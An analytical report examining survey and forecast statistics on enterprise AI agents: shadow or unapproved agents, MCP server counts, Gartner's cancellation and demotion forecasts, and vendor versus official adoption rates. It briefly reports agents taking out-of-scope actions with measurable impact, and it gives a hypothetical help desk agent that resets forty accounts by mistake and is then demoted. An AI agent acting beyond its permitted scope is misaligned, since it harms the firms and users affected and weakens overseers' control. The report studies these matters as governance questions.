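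As with out-of-scope actions, the share of firms with at least one discovery says little about the underlying rate, because it depends both on how many unknown agents there are and on how hard the firms look. Very different situations produce the same 82 percent:

| Unknown agents at the start of the year | Chance of finding each one | Chance of finding at least one | Average number still unknown at the end |
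|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 percent | 82 percent | 3.6 |
| 50 | 3.4 percent | 82 percent | 48 |
| 500 | 0.34 percent | 82 percent | 498 |

The Alliance reported in its headline that 82 percent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the figure is the share of firms that had found agents they didn't previously know about. A firm that found several in a year may well have more, but the survey didn't measure how many remain unknown.

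A firm can truthfully report both high visibility and the discovery of a stray agent, for example if it found the agent in March and bought a scanner in April. Firms that search well also find more agents. The Alliance nevertheless argues that the discoveries contradict the 68 percent who claimed high visibility, and at least half of the respondents (68 + 82 − 100) must have given both answers. Some of the confidence may reflect only the last check, since Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that monitoring was periodic at 59 percent of organizations. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) offers a more convincing interpretation, that many firms know enough to run their agents day to day but not enough to be sure their list is complete.

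That article describes each discovery as an "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT had not known about, a broader category than unsanctioned agents. Respondents most often found them in internal automation or scripting environments (51 percent) and on language model platforms (47 percent). Forty percent found them in purchased online software with built-in automation, where a supplier may have added an agent to a product the firm had already approved. Some of the "unknown" agents may have been approved and then forgotten, since only 21 percent of organizations had a formal process for retiring agents. Simko describes all the discoveries as agents or workflows "created entirely without the knowledge" of security, IT or governance teams, which would exclude the forgotten ones.

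### What workers report about themselves

Workers know what they have used, even if their employer doesn't. Okta's online survey of March 2026 covered seven countries and included 292 executives with authority over IT, security, data or engineering, and 492 knowledge workers in areas such as sales, customer service, marketing and accounting. The survey was double-blinded, which usually means that respondents and the sponsor don't know each other's identity. This should have made it easier for workers to admit to breaking rules.

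Fifty-two percent of the workers said they had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security, and 24 percent said they did so regularly. Okta describes them as 52 percent of "employees", but every worker in the sample had worked with AI in the previous three months. At a firm where 60 percent of knowledge workers use AI, the same behavior would give

0.52 × 0.60 = 0.31, or 31 percent of knowledge workers.

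The mix of countries also affects the overall share. The share was 67 percent in the United States but 32 percent in Germany and 31 percent in France. Americans and Britons made up 45 percent of Okta's respondents, and giving all seven countries equal weight would lower the overall share to about 49 percent. The German and French figures probably come from about 50 workers each, so they are rough.

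Workers can lack "explicit approval" without defying anyone. In the same survey, 57 percent of workers found their employer's AI policies unclear, hard to find or nonexistent, and 78 percent of those who used unapproved tools said their team already did so and considered it normal. But only 6 percent said they did so because they didn't know they needed approval, so most of them probably knew they needed it.

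Okta contrasts the 52 percent with the 90 percent of executives who were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools, and concludes that leaders "vastly underestimate" unapproved use. But the published question measured executives' confidence, not their estimates of unapproved use. An executive who saw from the network logs that half the staff use personal chatbot accounts could truthfully report good visibility. Okta also doesn't say that the executives and workers came from the same companies. The contrast gives some reason to doubt the executives, but a fairer test would compare their estimates of unapproved use at their own firms with what their staff report.

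The worker figure is even less informative about agents, because the question about approval covered any AI tool. In the survey, 68 percent of workers used agents and 62 percent used chatbots or language models. At least 20 percent (52 + 68 − 100) therefore used both an agent and an unapproved tool, but that tool could have been a chatbot in every case. The share who used an unapproved agent could be anything from zero to 52 percent.

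Okta's examples also make it hard to distinguish tools from agents. It defined agents for executives as autonomous systems that act without human intervention, but its examples were Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Einstein and GitHub Copilot. GitHub Copilot can work as an assistant, suggesting code for a programmer to accept or reject. In its agent mode, according to the network security company Netskope, it repeatedly changes and tests code until it determines that the task is complete. Some of the 92 percent of executives who reported moderate or widespread use of agents may therefore have been thinking mainly of assistants.

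### Respondents who could not tell

Few of these questions seem to have allowed "don't know" as an answer. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey that did. AvePoint, which sells data management and governance software, commissioned Osterman Research to survey 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programs. Of these, 21.1 percent did not know whether anyone was using unsanctioned tools to create agents for work.

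Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes them as "unable to account for unsanctioned agent activity", which is a broader failing. A firm may know that its staff use an unsanctioned tool but not know what the agents built with it do. It might also block every such tool and still miss an agent that someone built with an approved one.

AvePoint also writes that firms' ability to observe agents is "collapsing", but it gives no earlier figure for agents. It instead reports that the share of respondents who didn't know whether employees used unsanctioned generative AI rose from 6.3 percent in 2025 to 17.6 percent in 2026. Some of that increase could come from respondents becoming more realistic about what they could see.

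The remaining 79 percent thought they knew the answer, and about 76 percent of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could detect shadow agents. Respondents also estimated that 33.8 percent of employees had access to unsanctioned tools for creating agents, up from 26.3 percent a year earlier. These estimates don't measure how many employees used the tools, and almost any employee with an open internet connection could reach one. The sample came in equal parts from healthcare, finance and government, where rules on data tend to be strict, so the figures may not apply to other industries.

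### What scanners find

Security companies can also look for agents in their customers' networks and code, but their records usually show that software is running, not whether anyone approved it.

The most useful early figure comes from Netskope, which found in May 2025 that people at 5.5 percent of organizations were running agents built with popular programming frameworks on company premises. In a SailPoint survey that spring, 82 percent of respondents said their company used applications with agents. Netskope's figure is far lower mostly because it leaves out agents in cloud services and purchased software. Netskope calls the agents it counted a type of "shadow AI", but an approved project by a firm's own engineers would leave the same traces in the logs.

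Use of personal accounts is a better sign that an employer's approval is missing. Netskope found that 60 percent of people using generative AI applications at work in May 2025 used personal ones. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* cites a later Netskope report that puts the figure at 47 percent. These figures again cover tools, mostly chatbots, rather than agents.

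To detect agents, several companies look for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to other systems. ITPro reports that Salt Labs, Salt Security's research arm, detected MCP-related infrastructure in 22 percent of customer environments in August 2026, up from 16.7 percent in January. The August figure counts all MCP servers, yet it is well below the 33 percent of respondents in Salt's survey who had found an unauthorized or badly configured one.

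One possible explanation is that the survey attracted people who already had trouble with agents. Respondents could also count servers that their firm had since removed and misconfigured servers that had been approved, and Salt's detection may miss servers on employees' laptops. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that when Snyk, which sells tools for securing code, searched customers' code repositories instead, it found an agent framework or an MCP server in 1,004 of 3,044 accounts, or 33 percent. The first figure is a share of developers and the second is a share of accounts, but they show how much a count depends on what is scanned.

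Reco, another security company, compared the software it detected with what firms had authorized or governed. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports that 80 percent of AI tools, including browser extensions and MCP servers, were ungoverned, while firms had authorized 79 percent of their online business applications. The AI figure is a share of tools, so an extension that one person tried once may count as much as an assistant that the whole firm uses. It therefore doesn't show what share of AI use, or of agents, lacks approval.

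A few firms can also account for a large share of a count. Nightfall AI's *Nightfall Report* (2026) found 608 different MCP-related software packages in use across three months of its data, and one organization was running nearly 200 of them.

### What a sound count would need

Token Security's survey took place in January 2026, so its question about the past year covers most of 2025. Its results and the 54 percent figure in Zenity's survey suggest that unsanctioned agents were common in 2025 among the firms that took part. None of the surveys or scans shows what share of agents ran without approval.

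To find the share of agents that run without approval, researchers would first need a rule for which agents to count. Microsoft has a workable rule for its own usage data, which counts an agent as active if it is in production and has had at least one exchange with a user, or one run on its own, in the past 28 days. This leaves out abandoned experiments. Using this rule, Microsoft reported that more than 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies had active agents in November 2025, but the figure covers only agents built with two of its own products and does not separate approved agents from the rest.

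Researchers would also need a definition of approval, such as an entry in a company register that names the agent's owner and permissions. They could then search networks, code, laptops and purchased software at a random sample of firms, and compare the agents they find with each firm's register. They would have to search all the firms at about the same time, because MCP traffic quadrupled in ten weeks, according to Netskope's *Beyond Shadow AI* (2026).

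Even a thorough search misses some agents, but researchers can estimate how many by searching twice with different methods, as biologists do when they count fish in a lake. Suppose that a network scan at one firm finds 40 unregistered agents. The firm then promises not to punish anyone who comes forward, and employees report 30, of which 12 were also in the scan. The scan therefore caught 12 of the 30 reported agents, or 40 percent. If it caught the same share of all unregistered agents, the total is

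40 / 0.40 = 100.

The two searches found 58 different agents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 would still be unknown. The estimate assumes that an agent missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. A technician who hides an agent from the network scan may also not report it when the firm asks, which would make the true total higher than 100.

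## Gartner's forecast that over 40 percent of agent projects will be canceled

The most widely quoted figure on how often firms give up on AI agents is a prediction. On June 25, 2025, Gartner announced that more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects "will be canceled by the end of 2027" because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The forecast doesn't separate these causes, so a project that a firm drops purely to save money counts the same as one that it stops after an agent leaks customer data.

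Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the release, thought most agent projects at the time were early experiments or proofs of concept, driven mostly by hype and often misapplied. Verma also argued that models were not yet mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own. Models have since become much more capable, so that argument applies less to later projects.

In the same release, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents are "real". It accused many vendors of "agent washing", or relabeling chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents. "Thousands" implies at least 2,000, so at most 6.5 percent of vendors passed Gartner's test (130 / 2,000). Gartner didn't publish the names or the test. The estimate also doesn't show how many projects use real agents, since the 130 could include most of the large suppliers. But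 it leaves unclear whether the forecast would count a firm that buys a relabeled chatbot and drops it a year later as having canceled an agent project.

### An analyst's judgment

The 40 percent figure is a judgment by analysts. The release cites one poll, of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January 2025, and the poll's results concern investment in agents rather than cancellations. Nineteen percent said their organization had invested significantly in agents, 42 percent conservatively and 8 percent not at all, while 31 percent were waiting or unsure. At most, this shows that about 61 percent worked at organizations that had invested in agents and so may have had projects to cancel. People Matters' *More than 40% of agentic AI initiatives to fail within three years* nevertheless describes the forecast as "based on" the poll.

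Gartner's judgment could still be sound. The firm employs more than 2,500 business and technology experts, who may learn of failing projects long before those projects appear in a survey, and it refers clients to a longer report on the subject. But the release gives no method, starting number of projects, or definition of "project" or "canceled", so readers can't check the forecast.

The starting number matters because firms are adding agents quickly. Suppose a group of firms has 100 agent projects under way in June 2025 and starts 300 more before the end of 2027. By then it has canceled 50 of the original projects and 60 of the newer ones, which have had less time to fail. The firms have canceled 50 percent of the projects that existed when Gartner made its forecast, but of all the projects they ever had, the share is

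(50 + 60) / (100 + 300) = 0.275, or about 28 percent.

The forecast is right on the first count and wrong on the second. Actual growth may be much faster. ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* cites another Gartner prediction, that an average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. One project can produce many agents, but if that prediction is even roughly right, nearly all the agents in use at the deadline will be newer than the forecast.

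### One portfolio, five cancellation rates

The definition of "canceled" can change the result just as much, because firms start many trials they never meant to continue. An IT department might test its help desk agent on one floor for three months, switch it off as planned and study the results. As TechFinitive's *Gartner* says about an earlier forecast, the whole point of a proof of concept is to see if something works.

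Suppose that by the end of 2027, a portfolio of 100 agent projects has turned out as follows:

| What happened | Projects |
|---|---|
| Trial that the firm always meant to end, and ended on schedule | 30 |
| Pilot meant for production, which the firm dropped | 15 |
| Pilot meant for production, which the firm paused with no restart date | 10 |
| Agent that went live, which the firm later shut down | 5 |
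| Agent still in daily use | 40 |

An analyst could truthfully report any of these rates:

| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Cancellation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything no longer running | 60 / 100 | 60 percent |
| Everything that ended for good | 50 / 100 | 50 percent |
| Projects meant for production, with pauses as cancellations | 30 / 70 | 43 percent |
| Projects meant for production, without pauses | 20 / 70 | 29 percent |
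| Agents that went live | 5 / 45 | 11 percent |

Gartner's forecast would be correct in the first three rows and wrong in the last two, although the projects are the same in every row. Few firms would have this many trials of their own. beSpacific's *Omdia’s 2025 AI Market Maturity Survey Data*, a summary of a survey by the research firm Omdia, reports that 40 percent of enterprises were running between 6 and 20 AI proofs of concept, and only 4 percent were running more than 100.

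Whether the forecast comes true could depend on whether trials that end are counted as canceled projects. Verma described most agent projects in mid-2025 as experiments or proofs of concept. If 60 percent of projects were trials and two-thirds of those led to nothing, counting them as canceled would put the cancellation rate at 40 percent (0.60 × 0.67), even if no other project was canceled.

The forecast cancellation rate is also roughly what was usual for AI projects before agents were common, at least if most of the canceled projects are pilots. AI, Data and Analytics Network's *New Gartner Study Places AI’s biggest problem on production, not talent acquisition* reports an older survey in which an average of 54 percent of AI models moved from pilot to production, so 46 percent did not.

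Systems that go live may not last long either. Five days after the forecast, Gartner (2025) reported that 45 percent of leaders at organizations with high AI maturity said their AI initiatives stay in production for three years or more, compared with 20 percent at organizations with low maturity. These are shares of leaders rather than of projects, and some initiatives may have been too new to have lasted three years. Still, the figures suggest that many firms replace or retire AI systems within about three years, and the forecast covers two and a half. Few people would call it a failure if a firm ended a project by replacing its 2025 help desk agent with a better one in 2027.

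### The 2024 forecast about generative AI

A year earlier, in July 2024, Gartner (2024) made a similar forecast that firms would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. It gave the same three causes it later gave for agents, plus poor data quality. The release included one survey, conducted in late 2023, in which 822 business leaders reported average gains of 15.8 percent in revenue and 22.6 percent in productivity. These figures have no bearing on how many projects firms would abandon.

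Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* states that firms had abandoned at least 50 percent of projects after proof of concept by the end of "last year", well above the 30 percent in Gartner's 2024 forecast. The statement nearly repeats that forecast in the past tense with a larger number, and it lists the same four causes in the same words and order.

The only evidence on that page is Gartner's statement that it "analyzed hundreds of GenAI implementations" to identify the main reasons for abandonment. Gartner doesn't report how it chose the implementations or how many of them firms had abandoned. Because it was studying why projects fail, it may have sought out failures, and a sample chosen that way can't show how common failure is. Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran repeated the figure in Computer Weekly's *Why 50% of GenAI projects fail*, writing that "Gartner research found" it, again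 without giving a sample or survey date.

The figure is also older than the outcome it is supposed to describe. Gartner was already using it in June 2025, with six months still to go:

| Date | What Gartner wrote about generative AI projects | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Firms will abandon them after proof of concept by the end of 2025 | At least 30 percent |
| June 2025 | They "fail" | More than 50 percent |
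| January 2026 | They "stall before reaching production" | More than half |
| 2026 | Firms had abandoned them after proof of concept by the end of 2025 | At least 50 percent |

The June 2025 wording comes from Gartner's *The Top 10 Reasons Why GenAI Projects Fail* (2025), the description of a webinar recorded on the day of the agent forecast. The January wording comes from Gartner's *The Top 10 Reasons Why GenAI Projects Fail* (2026), which describes a shorter video on the same theme. The two wordings describe different outcomes, since a stalled project may start again and a project can fail after it has gone live. Gartner has published no data with any of these statements, though it may have done research in 2026 that confirmed the earlier number. The 50 percent figure is best treated as a second judgment by the same company.

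The 2024 forecast probably came true, because a survey by another research company had found rates above 30 percent for AI projects in general by late 2024. It was also easy to get right, because "at least 30 percent" covers every outcome from 30 to 100. If the 50 percent figure is accurate, a firm that had planned for losing three projects in ten would have lost five. The forecast of "over 40 percent" is open-ended in the same way.

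### Paused, failed and abandoned projects

A study that followed a set of agent projects and counted the cancellations would provide good evidence on Gartner's forecast. The published surveys measure other things, though some of their results closely resemble a cancellation rate.

EMA's 2026 survey for Cequence has the closest result on cancellations. According to TechInformed, the survey asked what had happened to *most* of the agent pilots that did not reach production. Nineteen percent of respondents said their organization had paused them indefinitely, 12 percent that it had discontinued or abandoned them, and 12 percent that it had restarted them from scratch. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 30 percent of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or formally discontinued, and Cequence puts the figure at 31 percent of pilots. But the 31 percent is a share of respondents (19 + 12),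 not of pilots, and the question leaves out every pilot that reached production.

A firm that ran 20 pilots, put 19 into production and paused one would answer "paused indefinitely". If one pilot in 20 had failed to reach production at every firm in the sample, the same answers would mean that firms had paused or discontinued about 1.6 percent of all their pilots (31 percent of 5 percent). The share could also be far higher than 31 percent if most pilots never reached production. Only the 12 percent who reported discontinued or abandoned pilots were clearly describing cancellations.

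Canceled pilots can leave a security risk, whatever the cancellation rate turns out to be. Cequence warns that many of these pilots had real access to systems and left behind credentials that nobody cleaned up. If a firm drops its help desk agent but leaves the agent's account open, the account can still reset passwords, and nobody has a reason to check it. Revoking a canceled agent's credentials takes little effort.

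The largest set of figures on abandoned projects comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025). In October and November 2024, its researchers surveyed 1,006 IT and business professionals in North America and Europe. On average, respondents said their organizations abandon 46 percent of AI projects between proof of concept and production. The researchers also reported that 42 percent of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17 percent a year earlier.

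That 42 percent is a share of companies, while Gartner's "over 40 percent" is a share of projects, so the similar figures don't confirm the forecast. The 46 percent is closer to what Gartner predicted, but it is an average that weights companies equally, regardless of how many projects each has. If one firm scraps 3 of its 4 proofs of concept and another scraps 8 of 40, the average of their rates is 47.5 percent ((75 + 20) / 2), but together they have scrapped only 11 of 44, or 25 percent.

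The respondents were also describing AI of every kind, before most firms had tried agents. S&P Global (2025) reports that 58 percent were still looking for opportunities to use agents and assistants, and that the rise in abandoned projects reversed an earlier downward trend. It attributes the rise to the haste with which firms adopted generative AI. If that is right, agents could follow the same course, because firms have adopted them in a hurry too. The next round of the survey was more mixed. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, a podcast from the same company, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) say that many AI initiatives are stuck in limited deployment, although firms see most projects as delivering value. These stuck projects haven't been canceled, and they may still be in limited deployment when the forecast falls due.

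A later Gartner survey points to a rate of outright failure below the forecast cancellation rate. In November and December 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders in infrastructure and operations, the part of IT that keeps a firm's systems running. Twenty percent of their AI use cases failed outright, 28 percent fully succeeded, and the other 52 percent fell in between. To reach a cancellation rate of 40 percent, firms would have to cancel all the failures and 38 percent of the use cases in between (20 / 52), which is quite possible if budgets tighten.

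The 20 percent covers all AI in those departments. The leaders most often saw failures in software that repairs systems automatically and in agents that manage work within and between systems, so the failure rate for agents is probably higher. By contrast, 53 percent reported successes in IT service management, which would include help desk agents.

Firms may also keep projects that they ought to end. IT-Online reports that in Gartner's mid-2026 CIO survey, 31 percent of respondents had guidelines for when a pilot should not move to production, and 17 percent had guidelines for abandoning low-value AI already in production. Firms can cancel projects without written rules, but a weak project with a senior sponsor can then easily continue for another year. Firms with rules for ending live projects were 2.6 times as likely to be in the group Gartner calls "vanguards", whose CIOs report better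 business results and say their chief executives value AI highly. The rules may not be the cause, since well-run firms tend to have more rules of every kind. Still, a high cancellation rate is not in itself a sign of bad management.

Cost pressure works in the other direction, as 58 percent of the CIOs reported more pressure to deliver cost improvements from AI. In ITPro's 2026 article, Verma expects agents to move into production faster but thinks firms will struggle to sustain deployments without tangible value. The article calls this pruning rather than abandonment.

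On this evidence, the forecast will probably come true if every trial that ends counts as a cancellation. If only projects that firms meant to put into production count, the rate could be above or below 40 percent. For agents already in daily use, a rate above 40 percent by the end of 2027 would be surprising, because even the most pessimistic of these figures mostly describe projects that never reached daily use.

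### The 2026 forecast about demoted agents

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40 percent of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they identify only after incidents in production. Unlike the 2025 forecast, this is a share of firms rather than projects, and it covers only agents that went live and only one cause.

The release describes four levels of autonomy for agents: reading data only, advising a person who then acts, acting with a person's approval each time, and acting alone within set limits. Demoting an agent presumably means moving it down this scale. If the help desk agent reset forty accounts by mistake and the firm then required a supervisor to approve every reset, the firm would have demoted the agent without canceling the project.

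A firm seems to count toward the forecast if it demotes even one agent, so the forecast share of firms, like the shares in the surveys, could reach 40 percent while almost all agents keep their autonomy. If each firm has 20 autonomous agents, and each agent independently has a 2.5 percent chance of being demoted or removed, about 40 percent of firms would demote or remove at least one (1 − 0.975^20 = 0.397).

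Some news outlets have confused the two units. The Japanese site ITmedia claims in the headline *「AIエージェントの約半数が"戦力外"になる」 なぜ企業は使いこなせない？* that about half of AI agents will become useless to their firms. The French trade site ChannelNews writes in *Gartner prédit le déclin des agents IA développés par des FDE* that 40 percent of agent *deployments* will be scrapped or demoted. The Brazilian magazine Exame correctly explains in *40% das empresas podem desativar agentes de IA até 2027* (2026) that the forecast does not mean firms will switch off 40 percent of existing agents.

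Gartner gives no method for this forecast either, and "by 2027" could mean before 2027 begins, which is only weeks away, or by the end of that year, which is also the deadline for the forecast about projects. In EMA's survey, 29 percent of firms reported an out-of-scope action with a measurable impact. Even if all of them had demoted an agent as a result, Gartner's forecast would come true only if more firms had incidents or if firms also demoted agents after near misses.

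ChannelNews also reports a newer Gartner forecast that by 2028, 70 percent of firms will abandon agent tools they built with vendor engineers working on the firms' premises, because of rising costs and the difficulty of adapting the software. A firm that gave up on agents in 2027 for those reasons could count toward both this forecast and the 2025 one, but not toward the forecast about governance.

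### How many cancellations come from weak controls

Gartner did not divide its 40 percent among the three causes, so weak risk controls could account for almost any share of the predicted cancellations. Cyprus Mail left out risk controls and reported only the other two causes, escalating costs and unclear business value.

The highest estimate comes from EMA's survey for Cequence. Infosecurity Magazine reports that concerns about security risk were a major factor in 48.5 percent of stalled pilots. That figure also equals 98 of the 202 respondents, so it may be another share of firms that somebody has turned into a share of pilots. Taken at face value, and applied to a cancellation rate of 40 percent, it gives

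0.40 × 0.485 = 0.194,

or about 19 percent of all agent projects. Security would be one major factor among several in these cases, so fewer projects would have survived if security had been the only thing to improve.

In other surveys, controls are a less prominent reason for failure. Infrastructure leaders in Gartner's survey who had seen AI fail often said they had expected too much, too fast. Thirty-eight percent blamed persistent skills gaps, and 38 percent blamed poor or limited data. Gartner reported no figure for risk controls. On its page about failed generative AI projects, Gartner puts poor choice of use case and lack of business value at the top of its list of reasons. In S&P Global's survey, a fifth of respondents said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or be canceled. That figure is a share of organizations, not projects, and an organization presumably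 needed only one such project to answer yes.

There is some indirect evidence that attention to risk helps projects survive. According to S&P Global, organizations with below-average failure rates were over 10 percentage points more likely to consider compliance and risk when choosing projects. But they also considered more factors overall, an average of 4.9 compared with 4.2, so they may just plan more carefully.

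A respondent could cite "security risk" for a project canceled because the firm's controls were weak or for one canceled because they worked. Suppose the security chief stops the help desk agent because the firm has no way to log what it does. Weak controls ended that project, and better logging might have saved it. If she stops it because the product works only with an administrator's role, the firm's controls worked as intended.

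The published figures are therefore consistent with anything from a small share to about half. A minority seems most likely, because value, cost, skills and data came up repeatedly in the surveys that asked about AI failures in general, and the one high figure comes from a sponsor that sells security. The 40 percent figure is not an estimate of the share of projects that will fail for lack of governance.

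### Scoring the forecast

Researchers could still score the 2025 forecast fairly, but they would have to settle the definitions before they saw the results. They could draw a random sample of firms and list every agent project that had its own budget and a named owner on June 25, 2025. Budget records from that time should make this possible. In January 2028 they would classify each project as still running, replaced by something better, ended as planned, paused or canceled. They would then publish the rates both with and without planned trials.

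A random sample of 400 projects would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the true rate were near 40 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish 40 percent from 50 percent, but not from 43 percent. In practice the researchers would need more projects, because projects at the same firm share a budget and a manager and tend to end together.

Gartner could do a cheaper version by adding questions to its annual CIO survey. It would need to ask for numbers of projects instead of percentages, so that a firm with two projects didn't count as much as a firm with two hundred. The cancellation rate would still look too low, because CIOs change jobs and people forget small projects that ended quickly.

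Gartner predicted the causes of cancellation as well as the rate, so anyone scoring the forecast should also record why each project ended, preferably from documents written at the time. If firms canceled 45 percent of their agent projects, but a third of those cancellations resulted from a merger or a change of strategy, only 30 percent of projects (0.45 × 2/3) would have ended for the reasons Gartner gave. The forecast as worded would then be wrong, even though most headlines about it would have been right.

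## Who answers: vendor samples compared with broader surveys

Nearly every survey of AI agents asks whether the respondent's firm uses them. Researchers can use the answers to check whether a vendor's sample is representative, because statistical offices in several countries also ask randomly chosen businesses about AI. If a vendor finds a larger share of firms using agents than a statistical office finds using any kind of AI, the vendor either asked a very different question or surveyed unusual firms.

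### From 91 percent to 1 percent

In the spring of 2025, 82 percent of SailPoint's respondents said their company used applications with agents. In Okta's survey, 91 percent of executives said their organization was using agents, for an average of nearly five purposes. The most common purposes included customer service (65 percent), IT support (55 percent) and coding (51 percent).

In Gartner's survey of 360 application managers in May and June 2025, 75 percent were piloting, deploying or had already deployed "some form of AI agents". Only 15 percent of the same group were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as tools that pursue goals and need no human oversight. The stricter definition lowered the figure by 60 points, even though the 15 percent included firms that were only considering such agents.

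In Gartner's survey of chief information officers (CIOs) from the same year, 17 percent of organizations had deployed agents and more than 60 percent expected to within two years, according to *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*. The 17 percent leaves out pilots, which probably explains much of the gap with the 75 percent figure. The survey also covers many emerging technologies, so a CIO with no interest in agents still had a reason to take part. The share with deployed agents was 37 percent in the next year's survey, so deployment more than doubled in about a year if Gartner kept the question the same.

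The lowest figure comes from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). For DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. They found that 16 percent used AI, and that 7 percent of those used "agentic AI". As a share of all businesses, that is

0.16 × 0.07 = 0.011, or about 1 percent.

DSIT's definition was broad. It counted pilots, and its examples included driverless vehicles and robotic process automation, an older kind of software that repeats routine office steps. But few people knew the term "agentic AI" when DSIT held longer interviews with 100 of the businesses, so some firms may have answered no despite having an agent inside a software package. The figure is based on only 59 firms that said they used agents. Even if the true share were five times as high, it would be far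 below the vendors' figures.

| Survey | Firms | What counted | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, April–May 2025 | All sizes | Using agents | 91 |
| SailPoint, published May 2025 | 1,000 or more employees | Using applications with agents | 82 |
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 250 or more employees | Piloting, deploying or deployed, some form of agent | 75 |
| Gartner, 2026 CIO survey | Size not stated | Deployed | 17 |
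| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 250 or more employees | Considering, piloting or deploying, fully autonomous agents | 15 |
| DSIT, February–May 2025 | 5 or more employees | Using or piloting "agentic AI" | 1 |

### What official statistics show

The main official surveys publish rates of AI use in general, not of agent use. Those rates set a rough upper limit on agent use, because a firm that uses an AI agent also uses AI. The limit is only rough because SailPoint's loose definition of an agent may cover software that a respondent to an official survey would not call AI.

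The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent did between December 2025 and May 2026. The share had reached 24.6 percent by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of charts by the consultancy Kent Applied based on the Census data. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison calculated from the October data that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7 percent over six recent surveys.

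In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording of its question, which raised the American figures considerably. It had asked about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that the old measure grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from 5.7 to about 9.6 percent. In November, under the new wording, the rate was 17.3 percent. Few firms can have taken up AI in those two months, so the new wording explains most of the jump. In manufacturing, the change raised the rate by 159 percent.

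The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, reports that 20.0 percent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021. The Eurostat figure covers firms with at least 10 employees. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives national rates from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, so a survey's mix of countries can change its result a great deal. Finland's rate was 37.8 percent in 2025, and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) puts it at 55 percent a year later.

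Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 20.2 percent of enterprises used AI in 2025. The survey's closest category to an AI agent was AI that automates workflows or assists in decisions, which 6.2 percent of enterprises used. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics found that 35 percent of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in June 2026. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 41 percent of businesses that handle digital data used it.

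The table shows the share of firms using AI of any kind.

| Source and period | All firms covered (percent) | Large firms (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT, February–May 2025 | 16 | 36 |
| CSO, 2025 | 20 | 58 |
| UK government, October 2025–January 2026 | 41 | 82 |
| Statistics Finland, spring 2026 | 55 | 83 (100 or more employees) |
| ONS, June 2026 | 35 | 49 |
| U.S. Census Bureau, to early October 2026 | 25 | 41 |

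The three British surveys put AI use among firms with at least 250 employees at 36, then 82, then 49 percent. The swing surely reflects differences in how the surveys measured use, rather than large firms taking up AI in the autumn and dropping it by the summer. The data survey counted any use of a free chatbot, even to look something up instead of using a search engine, while the ONS asked firms which of several AI technologies they used. DSIT spoke to the person in charge of technology and acknowledges that this misses tools that staff use on their own.

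Official statistics therefore don't provide a single correct rate to check the vendors' figures against. But SailPoint's 82 percent for agents alone, from spring 2025, is at the top of the official range for all AI at large firms, and most of the official figures are more recent. The data survey also asked firms that used AI whether they had tools that make decisions without human involvement. Of the large firms that used AI, 8 percent did, which is about 7 percent of all large firms with digital data (0.82 × 0.08). That is much closer to Gartner's 15 percent for fully autonomous agents than to its 75 percent for any form of agent.

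### How recruitment raises the figures

Leaving out small firms accounts for part of the gap. Counting only firms with at least 250 employees raises the rate of AI use from about 25 to 41 percent in the Census data and from 16 to 36 percent in DSIT's survey. This roughly doubles the rate, which is not enough to explain the difference between 16 and 82 percent.

Weighting can also change the result. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed American executives in November 2025 and estimated AI adoption at 78 percent, when the Census figure was about 18 percent. The Atlanta survey weights firms by employment, so its estimate approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce. Allen thinks the gap comes mainly from differences in who was sampled and what was counted.

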